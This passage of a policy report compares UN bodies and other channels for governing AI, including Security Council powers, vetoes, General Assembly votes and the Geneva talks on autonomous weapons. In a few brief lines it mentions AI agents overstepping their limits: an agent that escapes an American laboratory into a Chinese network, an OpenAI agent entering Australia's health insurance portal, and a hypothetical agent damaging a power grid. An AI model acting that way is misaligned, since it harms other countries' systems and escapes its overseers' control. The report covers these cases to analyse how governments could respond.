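The Council can also impose sanctions that every state has to apply. The United States and the European Union often impose their own, but a militia cut off from American banks can look for a bank elsewhere. Routine monitoring of the Council's arms embargo on Libya has already led experts to a possible AI weapon. In March 2021 they reported that forces there had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters a year earlier, and that such drones could attack without a data link to an operator. It is unclear whether the drones chose their own targets, and the manufacturer said they needed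 an operator's command. The report is still one of the best-known accounts of a possible autonomous attack.

Article 28 of the Charter requires the Council to be able to function continuously, so every member keeps a representative at UN headquarters. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, the Council condemned the invasion the same day and imposed a trade embargo four days later. The General Assembly can also act quickly. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly met in emergency session and condemned the invasion within a week, but it could not oblige any state to impose sanctions.

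### What people have asked the Council to do

Few of the proposals on AI would use these powers. The working group that Yi Zeng suggested in 2023 would study near-term and long-term challenges and advise Council members. He argued that experts could reach a consensus more easily. The Council has created such groups before, such as the one on children and armed conflict in 2005. But they usually decide by consensus, so one unwilling member could stop the group from recommending anything. Members who only want advice can form an informal group, as several did on climate and security in 2020.

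Switzerland and Malta wanted the Council to monitor AI, and Slovenia and Somalia later asked for regular briefings and monitoring. Both would require few resources, and no permanent member can veto a briefing. Their value would depend on whether the Secretary-General had information that members could not get from the news. At present he might not have it, because developers have no general duty to report incidents to the UN.

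Japan suggested that the Council itself use AI to make its decisions more efficient and transparent, monitor sanctions and detect early signs of conflict. Ghana wanted states to notify each other voluntarily about their AI-enabled systems and programmes, to make them less likely to start a war by mistake. Any group of states could exchange such notices without the Council.

Some proposals are much more ambitious. Blinken wanted the Council to help enforce norms, Poland wanted it to enforce limits on the use of AI against people, and Amodei asked it to back a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Blinken's and Poland's proposals would need the consent of governments that have since rejected global rules or never wanted them.

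Few of the proposals, therefore, both need the Council and could pass. Measures against terrorists are the main exception. After the Council's unanimous statement of September 2026, a binding resolution on terrorists' use of AI would be consistent with its actions in 2001 and 2004.

### Duplication and unequal membership

Polyanskiy objected in 2023 that the Council would duplicate the work of the autonomous-weapons group in Geneva and the General Assembly's group on computer security. Duplication can strain small countries, which may have only a few diplomats to cover every meeting. It also lets a government that loses an argument in one body start it again in another.

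But those two groups cover only two subjects. Neither has a mandate to deal with pathogens made with AI's help, and talks on how states should behave are poorly suited to dealing with an AI agent that nobody sent. The objection would also be more persuasive if Russia had helped the specialised talks succeed, but in Geneva it worked against them.

Brazil objected to the Council as the forum and preferred the General Assembly because every state has a seat there. Ghana said that limiting the spread of AI would be difficult without a global consensus. More than 50 UN members have never sat on the Council, and Africa, with 54 member states, has no permanent seat.

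Open debates only partly answer Brazil's objection, since states outside the Council can speak but not vote. Supporters of the Council have a better reply when a particular incident occurs, because fifteen governments can agree on a response faster than 193. Brazil also wanted the Council to be ready for incidents involving AI. Its objection is therefore stronger against general rules written by the Council than against an emergency measure.

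Russia's complaint that Western states have too many seats is more partisan, but the numbers partly support it. In both 2025 and 2026, six of the Council's fifteen members (40%) belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, whose 32 members make up about 17% of the UN.

The Council's Western members have only six votes, which is not a majority. With three allies they could force a meeting over Russia's objection, but Russia could veto anything beyond that. The Western members also lack a common approach, since France wants the Council to have a role and the United States opposes global rules.

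### The veto and the American refusal

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, can each veto Council measures. If an American company's AI agent damaged another country's power grid, the United States could block sanctions or a binding order. The Charter does require a party to a dispute to abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement, which should include a vote on whether to investigate. Members have rarely insisted on this, and the rule does not cover enforcement under Chapter VII.

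A permanent member could block a Council investigation of AI attacks, as Russia did with chemical attacks in Syria. In 2015 the Council and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons created a joint team to identify who was responsible for the chemical attacks. The team blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for several of them. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017. The following year, the organisation's members voted to let it identify attackers without the Council.

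A defender of the veto can answer that no other body can compel the United States or China either. Both can refuse to join a treaty or ignore an Assembly resolution. The United States never joined the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, and Germany and Japan walked out in 1933. The veto gives powerful states a reason to stay, and anything the Council adopts has at least their tacit consent. The veto is a good reason to expect little from the Council, but it is weak evidence that a different body would achieve more.

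CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), a Russian report, says that in September 2026 the American representative rejected any transfer of responsibility for AI to international organisations. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, replied that this served some major powers' attempt to keep their technological superiority through monopoly and "digital hegemony". Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there.

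The United States opposes all global schemes, which would be an obstacle in any global forum, so its opposition is not a reason to prefer the General Assembly or Geneva to the Security Council. It could still support exchanges of good practice, measures against terrorists and agreements with particular countries. Its position may also change, since it reversed when the presidency changed hands.

### The General Assembly on military AI

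The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved its first text on AI in the military domain in 2024. The vote was 165 to 2, with North Korea and Russia against and six abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The text named several dangers that worry Security Council members, including an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. It called for very little action. States with more expertise would help others voluntarily, and the Secretary-General would collect governments' views, mainly on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons, which talks in Geneva already covered.

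The United States voted for that text. A year later it voted against a similar one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American explanation that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control". A request for good practices and reports is far from centralized control, but the American delegation was objecting to where such requests might lead.

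A separate resolution in 2025 on the risks of putting AI into nuclear weapons command systems passed by 118 votes to 9, according to the United Nations. At least five of the world's nine nuclear-armed states (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) voted against it. France, Russia and the United States have all promised human control of nuclear decisions, so they may have objected mainly to being told how to keep that promise.

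These votes show that most governments are willing to discuss military AI in the Assembly, but that a large majority there cannot change the positions of the states with the most dangerous weapons. The Assembly's resolutions are still useful because they produce reports and a common vocabulary, and give diplomats from countries without AI industries a reason to learn the subject.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

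Governments have come closest to international law on military AI in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. It has 128 member states and works through protocols, which are separate agreements on particular weapons. In 1995, states agreed on a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. No army had yet used such lasers widely, so the convention has dealt with a new weapon in time at least once.

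Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for 13 years. Their expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). The report set out elements for a future instrument but did not settle whether that instrument would be binding.

The convention's members then met from 16 November for a review conference, held only every five years. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States,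 Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reported that delegates had spent hours that night arguing over a few words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had earlier led to the cancellation of some formal sessions. Guterres had wanted a treaty by 2026, but the members agreed only to keep working on a possible set of rules until 2028, without agreeing that the rules would be binding.

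Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the outcome an important achievement for a deeply divided world. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but could have been much worse. Both descriptions are fair, because the talks will continue with a deadline, but armies will have two more years to adopt these weapons.

Russia's conduct in UN talks on autonomous weapons weakens its argument for leaving military AI to specialised bodies. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on The Guardian, says that Russia obstructed stricter limits by dragging out the negotiations. Russia's ambassador to the UN has also said that his government sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА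 ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

The subject would not necessarily do better in the Council. In Geneva any of the 128 members can block a decision, while in the Council only five can do so alone. But those five include the United States and Russia, the governments that resisted binding rules in Geneva.

States that want a treaty can get around the consensus rule in two ways. They can negotiate outside the UN, as a group of governments did in 1997 when they agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states eventually joined that treaty, but China, Russia and the United States did not, and since 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left because they fear Russia. States can also take a text to the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took it to the Assembly,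 which adopted it by vote within a week. In both cases the treaty binds only the states that join.

### Computer security and civilian AI

The General Assembly's permanent mechanism on computer security began work after the earlier working group finished in 2025. In 2023, Brazil praised that group for making gradual progress despite bad relations between governments, and said AI was a crucial topic within its mandate. All states can take part in the new mechanism, including those with the most active hackers. The mechanism is unlikely to restrain an intelligence service, because its norms are voluntary and states decide by consensus.

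The UN's most useful product for an AI incident may be a modest directory of diplomatic and technical contacts for cyber emergencies. It opened in 2024, and more than 100 states have named contacts. If a country's payments system failed, a minister could use the directory to request help from the country where the intrusion seems to have started. Even if the contact there knew nothing yet, a quick, honest reply that they were checking would be better than silence.

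Civilian AI has its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025 together with the scientific panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* reports that Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus as a strong signal that the UN remained relevant, and that Iraq, speaking for a large group of developing countries and China, asked for their full inclusion and more help in building AI capacity.

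The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and discussed opportunities, gaps in access, safety and human rights. The United Nations (2026) said that governments, companies and others had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that all member states may attend, and that companies, academics and campaigners can register to take part. The Dialogue can therefore hear from the companies that build frontier models, which have no seat in most intergovernmental talks. It cannot bind anyone, and it does not cover military AI.

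The consensus behind this arrangement did not last. In February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the scientific panel and registered its "strong objection" to the panel as constituted, citing national sovereignty, according to the United Nations. The United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, is free to attend the Dialogue but has serious doubts about the arrangement the Dialogue belongs to.

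### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on the panel and the Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) cites a UN press release that puts the vote at 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. Several Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

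Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea sponsored the draft with Russia. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among the states that voted for it. The text affirms the UN's role in discussing civilian uses of AI and excludes military ones. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) that the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries.

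Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that Western governments were using pretexts to delay important decisions. Their stated objections were mostly about procedure and wording. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive talks had begun. The United Kingdom pointed out that there was no consensus. Russia answered that its text created no duplicate processes, although it had raised a version of the duplication objection itself in the Security Council in 2023.

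Chumakov could fairly claim a victory, but 104 states voted against the draft or abstained, and only 79 supported it. Some of that support was qualified. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the Dialogue.

The vote weakens the idea that a body with universal membership will agree more easily. Only 15 months earlier, the Assembly had created the panel and the Dialogue by consensus. The vote does support Brazil's point about who gets heard, because Cuba and others could press for a say in making the rules, and their votes counted as much as the United States'. But a seat is of limited use to a government that cannot afford to send an expert, and Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

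Voting patterns also help explain why governments disagree about which body should handle AI. Russia can win a vote on AI in the General Assembly, where developing countries form a majority, but would find it much harder to get the nine votes needed in the Security Council.

### An agency modelled on the nuclear one

When Guterres welcomed the idea of a new UN body for AI in 2023, he named three existing organizations as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses climate research. He wanted the new body to spread the benefits of AI, reduce its risks, run whatever monitoring states agreed on, and gather expertise that governments lack. The UN's scientific panel on AI now does some of what the climate panel does, but no UN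 body inspects AI developers as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites.

The IAEA's inspectors check whether a country's nuclear material is where its government says it is. If they find that material is missing or a site is undeclared, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council. It did so with Iran in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. An AI agency on this model would supply the Council with facts and still depend on it for enforcement.

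The comparison with nuclear inspections has a serious weakness. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to open. In AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the leading powers, and two of them, the United States and China, are among those five. An agency that exempted those two would mostly inspect countries that could not build a frontier model.

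Inspectors could probably find large data centres and count the chips in them, but they could not keep track of every copy of an AI model. Russia and the United States both oppose an international inspection body, and even in better conditions it would take years to create. The International Atomic Energy Agency was established in July 1957, more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953.

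### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have found it easier to deal with each other directly. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Trump's summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

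The United States and the Soviet Union set a good precedent for such a channel in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. They were rivals, but neither wanted a war over a mistake. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that leaves an American laboratory and turns up in a Chinese network.

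A channel fails if one side doesn't answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. An agreement between two countries also does nothing for a third. Australia, whose health insurance portal was entered by an OpenAI agent, would have to rely on its alliance with the United States.

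### How the bodies compare

| Body or process | Covers military use? | Can bind states? | Includes the main AI powers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Yes | Yes, all UN members | Yes, with vetoes for the United States and China |
| General Assembly resolutions on military AI | Yes | No | Yes, but the United States now votes against |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Yes, but only those weapons | Only states that join a protocol, and none exists yet | Yes, and any member can block |
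| UN mechanism on computer security | Yes, for states' cyber operations | No, its norms are voluntary | Yes |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | No | No | Yes, but the United States objects to the arrangement |
| Agency like the IAEA | It would depend on its treaty | Only states that join | It does not exist |
| US–China incident channel | Unclear | No known binding duties | Only those two |

Each of the alternatives covers only part of AI. The Dialogue and the scientific panel leave out military uses, the Geneva talks cover one kind of weapon, and the mechanism on computer security deals with what states do. This division makes sense for diplomats who want to avoid duplication, but an incident may not fit it. If a company's test goes wrong and a foreign government mistakes it for an attack, a civilian problem may become a military one within hours.

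The Council is the only existing body that could deal with the whole of such a crisis and issue binding orders. It would not need to decide first whether AI in general threatens peace, because it could treat the incident as a dispute between two states. It could not stop the attack itself. EconoTimes reported that Frederick Humphries, a Microsoft executive, told the Council that the median time from discovery of a security weakness to a working attack had fallen below 24 hours. Ambassadors need longer than that to agree on a text, but they might still be in time to stop a government from retaliating.

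To respond to an AI emergency, the Security Council's members would need to know what had happened, but the Council has no AI experts of its own and receives no reports from developers. Its members would probably spend the first days arguing about whose AI agent was involved. The Council would be much more useful in an emergency if states had already agreed on how to report incidents, which they could do in the General Assembly or among the few countries that have frontier developers.
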